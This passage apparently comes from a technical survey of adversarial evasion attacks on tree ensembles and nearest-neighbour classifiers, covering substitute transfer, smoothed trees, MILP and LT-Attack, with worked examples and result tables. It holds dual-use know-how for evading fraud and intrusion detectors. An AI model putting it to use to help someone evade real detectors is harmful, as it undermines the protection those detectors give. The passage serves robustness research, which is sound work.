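Papernot and colleagues suggest that substitutes copy the decision tree badly because it is non-differentiable. But the nearest-neighbour classifier is also non-differentiable, and the neural network substitute copied it well. Another possible reason is that a single tree depends on a few pixels, so it may label the slightly altered training images erratically, and a smooth model would find those labels hard to learn.

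A poor copy of the victim can still produce useful adversarial examples. In the transfer experiment, the source models were trained on the true labels of the digits, without using the decision tree's outputs, yet the tree misclassified many of their adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues didn't report the full attack against a decision tree, with a substitute trained on queries.

They ran the attack against models they had trained on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. With 800 queries and ε = 0.3, a logistic-regression substitute produced examples that Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Both models classified about 92% of unaltered digits correctly. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, while Google didn't disclose its method. These 2016 results don't show how well the attack works on random forests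 or boosted trees.

### Transfer to random forests and XGBoost

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested transfer on three tables closer to real uses: loan applications, phishing addresses and the survival of intensive-care patients. The victims included a random forest and an XGBoost model. The sources included several neural networks designed for tables and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL.

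A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on a large number of artificial tables. To use it on a new task, the user supplies labeled rows, called the context, together with the row to classify. The model predicts from the context without changing its weights. It is a convenient substitute because the attacker doesn't have to train anything and can still compute input gradients for numerical features.

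Djilani and colleagues used an attack that first runs a version of PGD, then a genetic search if PGD fails. Both parts take account of the rules of the data. The attacker's aim was to turn positive predictions into negative ones, so the table shows the percentage of positive rows that each victim still classified correctly. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Source of the examples | Loans: forest | Loans: XGBoost | Phishing: forest | Phishing: XGBoost | Patients: forest | Patients: XGBoost |
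|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 49.3 | 80.4 |
| The victim itself | 27.5 | 10.3 | 48.3 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 35.7 |
| The other tree model | 39.2 | 42.1 | 78.8 | 63.0 | 33.6 | 72.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 86.5 | 61.3 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| VIME (neural network) | 6.5 | 10.2 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 42.6 | 66.5 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 28.1 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 67.4 |
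| STG (neural network) | 55.4 | 58.5 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 47.2 | 73.2 |

Attacking a substitute can do more damage than attacking the trees directly. On the loan data, examples made on VIME reduced the forest's accuracy to 6.5%, while attacking the forest directly reduced it only to 27.5%. PGD can't run on the forest, so the direct attack relied on the genetic search alone, which missed many adversarial examples.

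The two foundation models were better substitutes than the other tree model in five of the six columns, but they were rarely the best overall. No substitute did well everywhere. VIME was very effective on the loan data but weak on the phishing-address and patient data. An attacker who can't test the victim would have trouble choosing a substitute.

STG looks like a poor source partly because it is hard to fool. On the loan data, the attack reduced STG's own accuracy only from 66.0% to 52.6%, and the table includes the inputs on which the attack failed. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate more narrowly, as the share of examples fooling the source that also fool the victim. If an attack on 100 inputs fools the substitute on 20 and the victim on 15 of those 20, the transfer rate is 75%, but the attacker has succeeded on only 15 of the 100 inputs.

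All the sources used data from the same datasets as the victims, with the original labels. A real attacker may have much less. Djilani and colleagues tested this with TabPFNv2 as both source and victim on the loan data. The victim's accuracy fell to 9.2% when the source had the victim's exact context, to 32.6% when it had a different set of 10,000 rows, and to 46.0% when it had a tenth of the victim's context. They didn't vary the attacker's data in the same way for forests and XGBoost. An attacker could also fill the context with rows labeled by the victim, which would combine a foundation model with the query method from 2016.

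### Replacing hard splits with sigmoids

An attacker who has the trees doesn't have to guess where the thresholds are. Castiglione and colleagues turn a trained tree ensemble into a smooth one by replacing every test, such as "is feature j above v?", with a sigmoid:

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(xⱼ − v) / (τσⱼ)))

Here q is the weight of the branch for values above the threshold, and the other branch gets 1 − q. The standard deviation σⱼ puts features with different units on a common scale, and the temperature τ sets how gradually the weight shifts between branches. This method replaces the whole model while the attack runs, whereas BPDA replaces a single component of a network.

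The first tree of the three-tree model, which tests whether x₁ is above 0.5, becomes 2q − 1. Suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.3. At x₁ = 0.3, the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature τ | Smooth output (original: −1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1.000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸⁶ |
| 0.01 | −1.000 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.1 | −0.997 | 0.085 |
| 1 | −0.322 | 1.49 |
| 10 | −0.033 | 0.17 |

At low temperatures, the slope is too small to be useful, as with the earlier soft trees. At τ = 1, it is large, but the output is far from −1. Raising the temperature further makes the output even less accurate and flattens the slope again.

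An inaccurate smooth model can produce adversarial examples that don't work on the trees. For example, suppose all three tests have a temperature τ of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An FGSM step with ε = 0.15 moves the input (0.3, 0.5), which is class B, to (0.45, 0.65). The smooth sum there is +0.11, or class A, but the original sum is still −0.5 because x₁ hasn't reached 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the smooth sum at the same point is −0.18, which gives class B, as the trees do.

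### Following one path per tree

In a tree with several levels, the smooth model sends the input down every branch, with a weight on each. A leaf's weight is the product of the weights on the path to it, and the tree's output is the weighted average of its leaf values. An exact gradient must therefore include every leaf. A tree with 12 levels can have 4,096 leaves, although each path contains only 12 tests.

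Castiglione and colleagues reduce the work by treating the weights as probabilities. For each tree, they follow a single random path from the root to a leaf, choosing each branch with its probability. They can then estimate the gradient from that path with the log-derivative trick, which uses the identity

∇P = P · ∇log P

where P is the probability of a path. If v_p is the value of the leaf at the end of path p, the gradient of the tree's output is

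Σ_p v_p ∇P_p = Σ_p P_p · (v_p ∇log P_p)

The right-hand side is the average of v_p ∇log P_p over random paths, so one random path gives an unbiased estimate. The logarithm turns the product of the branch weights into a sum, with one term for each test on the path.

With τ = 1, the single test in the table has q = 0.34. The random path goes to the +1 leaf about 34% of the time, giving a slope estimate of 2.20, and otherwise to the −1 leaf, giving 1.13. The average is 1.49, the exact slope in the table. One path per tree was enough in their experiments, probably because the errors partly cancel out across many trees.

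Smooth trees still have nearly flat areas where a search can get stuck. To help it escape, the attack also multiplies one randomly chosen feature by a random factor close to 1 at each step. This keeps the noise proportional to the feature's value, but it can't change a feature whose value is zero.

### Results on smoothed trees

Castiglione and colleagues tested random forests with 100 trees and XGBoost models on three public datasets. They measured the budget in percentiles. With ε = 0.2, a feature at its median can move anywhere between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the training data. The table compares the accuracy after their attack, using all paths, with the accuracy after two score-based attacks, NES and a genetic algorithm called GenAttack:

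| Dataset and model | No attack | Smoothed trees | GenAttack | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, forest | 71.9% | 44.8% | 42.9% | 45.6% |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 75.3% | 42.3% | 25.4% | 41.5% |
| Adult Salary, forest | 77.6% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Adult Salary, XGBoost | 85.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Breast Cancer, forest | 95.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Breast Cancer, XGBoost | 96.0% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 9.1% |

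Random changes within the same budget reduced the salary forest's accuracy to 43.7% but left the cancer forest's at 89.9%. The smooth gradient therefore helped on both forests, but random changes alone could have caused nearly half of the salary forest's errors under attack.

The main advantage of smoothing is speed. On the forests, the attack was more than ten times faster than NES and more than 100 times faster than GenAttack. Following one random path per tree instead of all paths made it another two to eight times faster, and accuracy after the attack was at most 1.6 percentage points higher.

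Castiglione and colleagues chose the temperature by trying several values, and the choice made a large difference. A temperature of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001, but 1 did badly on German Credit because many examples that fooled the smooth model didn't fool the original.

### Checking the result on the victim

An adversarial example counts only if the real victim misclassifies it. An attack on the linear substitute for the three trees, 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5, can succeed on the substitute but fail on the trees. From (0.3, 0.1), an FGSM step with ε = 0.29 reaches (0.59, 0.39), where the substitute's label changes to class A but the trees still predict class B. No perturbation of at most 0.29 per feature changes the trees' prediction, because x₂ can't reach 0.4 and x₁ can't reach 0.7.

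A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Suppose all of the attacker's queries had x₂ below 0.4. The trees' label then depends only on whether x₁ is above 0.7, and the substitute learns that rule. It matches every label the attacker received, and would match the victim on 88% of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. But its gradient for x₂ is zero, so from (0.3, 0.3) with ε = 0.25, FGSM moves only x₁ and reaches (0.55, 0.3), which is still class B. Raising x₂ by 0.25 as well would have given (0.55, 0.55), which is class A.

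An evaluator who saw only this failure might think that the trees were robust. In Djilani and colleagues' loan results, an evaluator who used only STG as the substitute could also overestimate the forest's robustness, because the forest kept 55.4% accuracy against examples from STG but only 6.5% against those from VIME. It is safer to try several substitutes and count an input as vulnerable if any of them produces an example that fools the victim.

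Even an attack that uses every threshold in the model can miss adversarial examples. On German Credit, the smoothed attack left XGBoost with 42.3% accuracy, while GenAttack reduced it to 25.4% using only the model's scores. Adding noise to the smoothed attack lowered accuracy only to 36.3%. Castiglione and colleagues warn that their method may not find every weakness and that wrongly declaring a model robust could cause harm.

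Starting a label-only attack from a transferred example can also save queries, because the attacker may begin with a smaller change to the input. For the original input (0.3, 0.3), the example transferred from the linear substitute was (0.51, 0.51), at an L2 distance of 0.30. The earlier HopSkipJump example started much farther away, from (0.9, 0.9), at a distance of 0.85.

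## How can an attacker use the structure of the trees?

An attacker who has a tree model's files can read every threshold and leaf value. Castiglione and colleagues use these values to build smoothed trees, which have a gradient. The attacker can also search the thresholds and leaves directly, which avoids the errors that smoothing adds. With enough computing time, a direct search can find the smallest change to the input that changes the model's prediction.

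### One tree

Papernot and colleagues knew of no earlier attack designed for decision trees when they published theirs in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Find the leaf that the input reaches.
2. Go up to the parent node and look on its other side for a leaf with a different class.
3. If there isn't one, go up another level and look again.
4. Change the features tested on the way to the new leaf so that the input ends up there.

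*ART decision tree classifier attack*, an example notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, applies this attack to a tree with four features. The attack finds a leaf of another class after going up one level and must change two features to reach it.

The new leaf is close in the tree, but reaching it may change the input more than necessary. For example, a fraud-detection tree might first test whether delivery takes more than 4.5 days and accept the payment if it does. For faster deliveries, it flags amounts above 500 euros. The tree flags a payment of 900 euros with four-day delivery, and the neighbouring leaf covers amounts up to 500 euros, so the attack lowers the amount by 400 euros. The fraudster could instead have kept the full 900 euros by accepting delivery in five days.

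Finding the smallest change takes a little more work. Each leaf covers a box of inputs bounded by the thresholds on the path to it. The attacker measures the distance from the input to every box with a different class and picks the closest. With amounts in thousands of euros and times in tens of days, the payment is at (0.9, 0.4). The box for small amounts is 0.4 away and the box for slow deliveries is 0.05 away, so the attacker picks the second. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 of these calculations, so a single tree is one of the special cases that an attacker can solve exactly in polynomial time.

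Small trees can be very easy to fool. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports attacks on trees with at most four levels, trained on two credit datasets and one about criminal reoffending. All the features were yes-or-no questions, and the attacker could flip one answer per record. This cut accuracy by at least 60% for every tree but one. However, one flip can represent a large change, such as a rise in income from far below a threshold to above it.

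### Why many trees are harder

An ensemble's label depends on the sum of the leaf values from all its trees, so changing which leaf an input reaches in one tree often doesn't change the label. The attacker needs to find one leaf in each tree such that the sum of their values gives the other class and a single input can reach all of them.

The three-tree model has two leaves per tree, which makes eight combinations of leaves. Two are impossible because x₁ would have to be at most 0.5 and also above 0.7. The other six are the rectangles in the model's output table. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

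Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. They showed that any 3-SAT problem, a standard hard problem in computer science, can take the form of a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The translation has three parts:

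- Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
- Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false.
- If there are m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −m. All other leaves have the value +1.

If every clause is true, the sum is m. If at least one is false, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. So an input with a positive sum exists only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

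For example, take the two clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or b or not c". The input (1, 0, 0) makes both true, so the sum is 2. The input (1, 0, 1) makes the second clause false, so the sum is 1 − 2 = −1. A fast method that could find an input with a positive sum in any ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows such a method.

The proof shows that, in the worst case, it is hard to find any input of the other class, at any distance. In practice, attackers can usually take one from a dataset or find one with a few random tries, and the difficulty is finding a close one. Kantchelian and colleagues also point out that ordinary training may produce ensembles that are easier to attack than the ones in the proof.

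### Boosted stumps

A stump is a tree with a single test, like each tree in the three-tree model. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to solve the L∞ problem exactly for a sum of T stumps in time proportional to T log T. Most of that time is spent sorting the thresholds.

Their method is fast because it can treat each feature separately. An L∞ budget gives every feature its own range, and each stump tests only one feature. The attacker finds the best value for x₁, then the best value for x₂, and adds up the results. From (0.3, 0.3), the three trees give:

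| Budget ε | Best total from the x₁ trees | Best total from the x₂ tree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 0.15 | −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 0.21 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |

The sum turns positive once x₁ can cross 0.5, so the smallest adversarial change is just above 0.2 in L∞ distance. The sum is negative at 0.15, which proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance.

This doesn't work for L1 or L2, because the features share one budget and a larger change to x₁ leaves less for x₂. It also fails for deeper trees, where one tree can test several features, so Andriushchenko and Hein compute a bound for those. For each tree, they take the leaf that is best for the attacker within the budget, without checking whether one input can reach all of these leaves. If the sum of the leaf values still has the correct sign, the input is safe. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive.

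Adding the best leaf of each tree can overestimate the score an attacker can reach, because one input may not reach all of those leaves. For example, two trees might both test whether x₁ is above 0.5. One gives +1 above the threshold and −2 below it, and the other gives −2 above and +1 below. Their sum is −1 for every input, so the label can't change. But with a budget that reaches both sides of the threshold, the best leaf of each tree is +1, so the bound is +2.

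### Writing the attack as a mixed-integer program

For general ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and give it to a commercial solver. A MILP minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers.

The program has one variable for each test, called a predicate variable. If the same test appears in several trees, they share a variable. The three-tree model has three of them:

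- p₁ is 1 if x₁ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- p₂ is 1 if x₂ is above 0.4, and 0 otherwise.
- p₃ is 1 if x₁ is above 0.7, and 0 otherwise.

The program also has a variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 if it doesn't. Write aₖ for the upper leaf of tree k, the one above the threshold, and bₖ for the lower leaf. The constraints are:

| Purpose | Constraint |
|---|---|
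| The tests must agree with each other | p₃ ≤ p₁ |
| The input reaches one leaf in each tree | a₁ + b₁ = 1, a₂ + b₂ = 1, a₃ + b₃ = 1 |
| The leaves must agree with the tests | a₁ = p₁, a₂ = p₂, a₃ = p₃ |
| The model must predict class A | (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + 0.5(a₃ − b₃) ≥ 0 |

The first constraint holds because a value above 0.7 is also above 0.5. The last one allows a sum of exactly zero, but the three trees never produce one. Replacing the leaf variables with the tests reduces it to

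2p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃ ≥ 2.5

Deeper trees need one adjustment. An input may never reach a test in the lower part of a tree, so the program can't always tie that test to a leaf. Instead, the constraint is

(sum of the leaves on the "yes" side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of the leaves on the "no" side)

If the input goes to the "yes" side, p must be 1, and if it goes to the "no" side, p must be 0. If it goes to another part of the tree, this constraint does not restrict p.

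### What the program minimises

The program doesn't need variables for x₁ and x₂ themselves. The cheapest way to get a feature into a new interval is to move it just past the nearest threshold, so the tests alone determine the size of the change. From (0.3, 0.3), x₁ has to move 0.2 to cross 0.5 and another 0.2 to cross 0.7. The feature x₂ has to move 0.1 to cross 0.4. This gives an expression for each norm:

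| Norm | Minimise |
|---|---|
| L0 | p₁ + p₂ |
| L1 | 0.2p₁ + 0.1p₂ + 0.2p₃ |
| L2, squared | 0.04p₁ + 0.01p₂ + 0.12p₃ |
| L∞ | d, where 0.2p₁ + 0.2p₃ ≤ d and 0.1p₂ ≤ d |

The program uses the square of the L2 norm because it is the sum of the squared changes to the features. The weight of 0.12 is how much the squared norm increases when x₁ moves by 0.4 instead of 0.2 (0.16 − 0.04). The L∞ norm is a maximum rather than a sum, so for that norm the program adds a variable d that must be at least as large as the change to every feature.

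Three combinations satisfy all the constraints. Their sizes, ignoring the tiny extra amount needed to cross each threshold, are:

| p₁, p₂, p₃ | Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | x₁ past 0.5 and x₂ past 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.224 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | x₁ past 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | x₁ past 0.7 and x₂ past 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.412 | 0.4 |

Under L0, the best attack changes only x₁, while under the other three norms it changes both features by smaller amounts. Without the constraint p₃ ≤ p₁, the solver could also return p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1, p₃ = 1, which satisfies 2p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃ ≥ 2.5 but doesn't describe any real input.

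The attacker can add rules about the data as further constraints. If the model stores a merchant's category as a row of zeros with a single 1, the predicate variables for that row must add up to 1. If the attacker can't change a field, its predicate variables keep their original values. The solver then finds the smallest change that produces a permitted record, so the attacker doesn't have to discard impossible records afterwards.

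### How the solver finds the answer

MILP solvers use branch and bound, which can rule out many combinations without trying them. It starts by letting the predicate variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. On the three trees, the fractional solution with the smallest L1 distance is p₁ = 0.25, p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0, at a distance of 0.15. No real input matches this solution, because an input either passes a test or fails it, but 0.15 is a lower bound on the true minimum.

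The solver then splits the problem by fixing p₁:

- If p₁ is 0, then p₃ must also be 0, and 2p₂ can't reach 2.5. The solver discards this branch.
- If p₁ is 1, the cheapest fractional solution costs 0.225. The solver splits again by fixing p₂.
- With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 1, the cost is 0.3, and all the variables are whole numbers. This is a real adversarial example.
- With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, even the fractional solution costs 0.3. The solver can discard this branch too, because it can't beat the example it already has.

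The answer is therefore 0.3. On a large ensemble, the number of branches can grow exponentially, and the search may take hours. If the attacker stops it early, the best example found gives an upper bound on the smallest change, and the remaining branch with the smallest change so far gives a lower bound.

### Which models were easiest to fool?

Kantchelian and colleagues used the solver to compare different types of model at telling handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained the models on 11,876 images and attacked 100 test images that every model had classified correctly.

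| Model | Test error | Attack under L1, L2 and L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two versions | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Gradient-based |
| SVM with an RBF kernel | 0.25% | Gradient-based |

A convex polytope machine computes 30 linear scores for each class and compares the highest ones, much like a shallow neural network.

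The boosted trees and the random forest were fooled by the smallest changes under all four norms, although they were among the most accurate models. The SVM appeared to be the hardest to fool. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* gives exact figures for boosted trees on the same two digits. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the smallest change averaged 0.065 under L∞ and 0.183 under L2. This L2 size is equivalent to changing a single pixel by less than a fifth of its range.

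The comparison may overstate how much more robust the neural network and the SVM are than the trees. The solver found the smallest possible change for the trees, but a gradient-based attack can miss smaller changes, so it gives only an upper bound on the smallest change. The L0 attack on the neural network and the SVM was a greedy search, which has the same problem.

The solver also attacked logistic regression and the convex polytope machine exactly, and both were harder to fool than the trees. The neural network's results were very similar to those of the convex polytope machine. On this task, the trees were more fragile than several other models, but their ranking against the neural network and the SVM is less certain.

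### When the attacker controls only some features

In the digit task, the attacker can change every pixel. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, got very different results on network traffic, where the attacker could change only 42 of 82 features, including the size and timing of the packets they sent. The server's replies had to stay the same.

Zaro ran the exact MILP attack on a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect malicious traffic, with thresholds set to raise a false alarm on about 1% of normal traffic. At ε = 0.5, which lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about five, the solver proved that the forest would still detect at least 98.8% of malicious flows and XGBoost at least 99.3%. Across both models, two budgets and five random seeds, it found only 55 adversarial examples. Another 49 cases were undecided because the solver ran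 out of time or returned an input that didn't fool the real model.

The neural networks did much worse than the trees. At the same budget, a score-based attack that changes one feature at a time reduced detection to 18.7% for a convolutional network and 66.7% for a transformer. This ranking is the opposite of the one on digits, and the method of attack can't explain it, because this time the trees faced the stronger attack.

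Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits may use features that the attacker can't change, but hasn't tested this. In the three-tree model, for example, no change to x₂ can produce class A if x₁ is fixed at 0.3. Alternatively, malicious and normal traffic may be far apart in this dataset, since all the models detected nearly all the unaltered attacks. But the digit models were also almost perfect on unaltered images, and the trees were still easy to fool.

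### Changing one feature at a time

The exact attack can be too slow for a large model or for thousands of inputs. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore also designed a greedy attack for the L0 norm. It repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the other class, until the label flips.

Finding the best change quickly is difficult. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 15 tests each has up to 15,000 thresholds. To try a value beyond each one, an attacker would have to run all 1,000 trees up to 15,000 times for a single step.

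Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this with a method they call symbolic prediction. It goes through each tree once, following every path that the input could take if one feature were different, and abandons a path as soon as it requires a second change. At each leaf it reaches, it records the feature, the values that lead there and the effect on the score. From (0.3, 0.3), the three trees give:

- Tree 1: x₁ above 0.5 adds 2.
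- Tree 2: x₂ above 0.4 adds 2.
- Tree 3: x₁ above 0.7 adds 1.

The attack then adds up the effects that overlap. Moving x₁ above 0.7 adds 3, more than any other single change, and raises the score from −2.5 to +0.5. The attack succeeds in one step and finds the best L0 solution. Kantchelian and colleagues used the method to make more than 11 million adversarial examples for adversarial boosting, which trains trees to be more robust.

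Like Square Attack, the greedy attack can fail when no single change improves the score. It also does not account for how far a feature moves. In the example, it changes x₁ by 0.4, twice the smallest L∞ change.

Zaro used a related search that stays within an L∞ budget. For each feature, the search tries values just below and just above each threshold within reach, or around a random 24 thresholds if there are more. It also tries both ends of the permitted range, and keeps the best value. After three passes over the features at ε = 0.5, the forest still detected 99.3% of malicious flows and XGBoost 99.2%. The MILP results were about the same, so the simpler search had missed few adversarial examples on this data.

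### Cube attack

Andriushchenko and Hein's Cube attack also changes a few features at a time, but it picks them at random. It moves each chosen feature to the edge of its permitted range and keeps the change if the score moves towards the wrong class. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko later developed for images, uses the same principle.

Cube was designed for tree ensembles, but it doesn't use their thresholds. It needs only the model's scores, so an attacker can run it without a copy of the model. However, it may make many queries that don't cross a useful threshold.

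Cube usually finds smaller changes than label-only attacks, but *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* reports an exception on a breast-cancer dataset. Cube's average L∞ change was 0.530, compared with 0.258 for Sign-OPT and an exact minimum of 0.222. The model had only four trees, so many random changes may have left the score the same, which would have given the search no information about which changes helped.

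### LT-Attack: changing one leaf at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh designed LT-Attack, the method presented in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, to use the trees' structure without solving a full MILP. "LT" stands for leaf tuple, the list of leaves that an input reaches, one per tree. All inputs with the same leaf tuple are in the same box and get the same score. The attack moves from box to box:

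1. Start from any misclassified input and find its leaf tuple.
2. List the tuples that differ from it in one tree's leaf and that some input can reach.
3. Keep the ones that are still misclassified, and measure how close each box comes to the original input.
4. Move to the closest box if it is closer than the current one. Otherwise, stop.

On the three trees, suppose the original is (0.3, 0.3) and the attack starts at (0.9, 0.9), where all three thresholds have been passed. The nearest point of this box is just past (0.7, 0.4), at an L∞ distance of 0.4. The attack considers changing each tree's leaf:

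| Tree to change | New region | Score | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | Impossible | – | – |
| Tree 2 | x₁ above 0.7, x₂ at most 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tree 3 | x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7, x₂ above 0.4 | +1.5 | 0.2 |

It changes tree 3's leaf and reaches the best possible L∞ distance in one step. A label-only attack would have to search along the decision boundary to get there.

The result depends on the starting point. The point (0.9, 0.3) is past only the two x₁ thresholds, and the nearest point in its region is just past (0.7, 0.3), again at a distance of 0.4. Changing tree 3's leaf reduces the distance to 0.2 but turns the label back to class B. Changing tree 2's leaf keeps class A, but the distance is still 0.4. The attack stops there because it would have to change both leaves at once to reach the better region. Label-only attacks can get stuck at the same point.

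LT-Attack does have a guarantee that goes beyond single changes. Its final result is at least as good as any adversarial example that combines leaves from the neighbouring tuples closer to the original, whether or not those tuples are misclassified. In the example, the only closer neighbour has tree 2's lower leaf. The better solution needs tree 2's upper leaf, so the guarantee doesn't cover that solution.

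To avoid getting stuck, LT-Attack starts from 20 random adversarial examples and returns the best result. When it stops, it also tries up to 300 small random changes to the input and continues if one of them leads to a closer adversarial example.

### Why LT-Attack is fast

At each step, the attack checks only the trees whose thresholds form the sides of the current box that face the original input. Changing the leaf of any other tree can't reduce the distance, and this rules out most trees. On a model for handwritten digits with 400 relevant trees, the attack compared about 368 tuples per step, which takes about as long as running the model once. Label-only attacks usually need hundreds of queries per step.

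Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh also tested two simpler ways of choosing the next box on the same digit model. Crossing one threshold of one feature at a time took 0.069 seconds per image and gave an average L2 change of 0.229. Trying every leaf of every tree, even when this also moved the input to different leaves in other trees, reduced the average change to 0.081 but took 2.37 seconds. LT-Attack without its random changes took 0.105 seconds and gave an average change of 0.108. Searching by leaf helps because reaching a new leaf may require changing several features, and a search that changes one feature at a time can stop before it gets there.

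The full comparison on the digit model, which has ten classes and 200 trees for each, shows how much an attacker gains from using the structure:

| Attack | What it uses | Average L∞ change | Compared with the optimum | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | Tree structure | 0.014 | 1 | 375 s |
| LT-Attack | Tree structure | 0.029 | 2.07 times | 0.237 s |
| Cube | Scores | 0.056 | 4 times | 4.42 s |
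| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0.117 | 8.36 times | 1.8 s or 28.7 s |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 0.195 | 13.93 times | 3.70 s |

The paper gives two times for HopSkipJump and notes that its running time fluctuates. The MILP figures are averages over 50 images, rather than the 500 used for the others, because the solver was very slow.

An evaluator who used only Sign-OPT would think that the model could withstand changes almost 14 times larger than it can. LT-Attack's error is much smaller, but a factor of two still matters. With a budget of 0.02, for example, LT-Attack could miss adversarial examples for many images.

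The gap was smaller on most of the other datasets. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, LT-Attack and the MILP both found changes averaging 0.004 after rounding, but LT-Attack took 0.036 seconds per input and the MILP took 52 minutes. On random forests, LT-Attack's average L2 change was at most 7% above the optimum on all nine datasets.

### Faster searches since 2020

*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2016 MILP as still the most frequently used method for attacking tree ensembles and checking their robustness. It compares the MILP with Veritas, a faster approximate method from 2021. Veritas searches within a fixed L∞ distance of the original input for the input that the model misclassifies most confidently, whereas the MILP searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

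Veritas picks one leaf from each tree in turn, and each leaf must be compatible with those already picked. It uses an estimate of the final score to choose which partial combination to extend next. Starting from (0.3, 0.3) with a budget of 0.25, an attacker can reach either leaf of trees 1 and 2 but only the lower leaf of tree 3, because x₁ can't reach 0.7. The best combination is +1, +1 and −0.5, for a score of +1.5. Any input with x₁ between 0.5 and 0.55 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.55 gets this score.

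Cascioli and colleagues ran both methods on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, where the model had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. On XGBoost, the MILP took 20 minutes in total and Veritas took 1.1 minutes. The MILP's average of 0.12 seconds per image is far below the 375 seconds in the LT-Attack comparison, but the models and tasks were different, so running times from one study are a poor guide to those in another.

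They then made both methods faster by using the results of earlier attacks. Adversarial examples for the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. On the digits and on a web-spam dataset, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their method first attacks up to 500 inputs, counts which features change most often, and allows later attacks to change only those. Since all the other features keep their values, it can remove every branch that the input can no longer reach.

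A failed search on the smaller trees doesn't prove that the input is safe. Suppose the method allows only x₁ to change in the three-tree model. Tree 2 then always gives −1, and x₁ has to pass 0.7 to change the label. With a budget of 0.25, the search finds no adversarial example, although (0.51, 0.41) is one. In the experiments, the reduced search missed an average of 6.4% of the inputs that the full search could attack, and 11.8% in the worst case.

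To avoid these misses, the attacker can run the full search whenever the reduced one fails. This restores the guarantee of the full search but loses some of the speed. On the XGBoost digit model, the reduced search made the MILP 6.3 times faster on its own and 5.5 times faster with the fallback. The attacker needed the fallback in 22% of cases on random forests, compared with 8% on XGBoost.

Random forests were also generally slower to attack. The MILP hit a six-hour limit on six of the ten forests before it had tried all 10,000 inputs. In the LT-Attack comparison on digits, however, the MILP took 21 seconds per image on a forest and 375 seconds on boosted trees. Both of those models had trees with at most eight levels, while Cascioli and colleagues tuned each model separately. The running time may therefore depend more on the size and depth of the trees than on whether the model is a forest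 or a boosted ensemble.

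## How are nearest-neighbour classifiers attacked?

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and has no thresholds or weights to read. To label a new input, it finds the k stored examples closest to that input, usually by L2 distance, and returns the most common label among them. For example, if k is 5 and three of the five closest stored payments were fraudulent, the classifier flags the new payment.

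### Cells around the training points

When k = 1, the classifier gives each input the label of its nearest training point. The inputs closest to a given training point form that point's Voronoi cell. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that the decision boundary consists of faces of these cells. Under L2 distance the cells are convex, so a straight line between two inputs in the same cell stays inside it.

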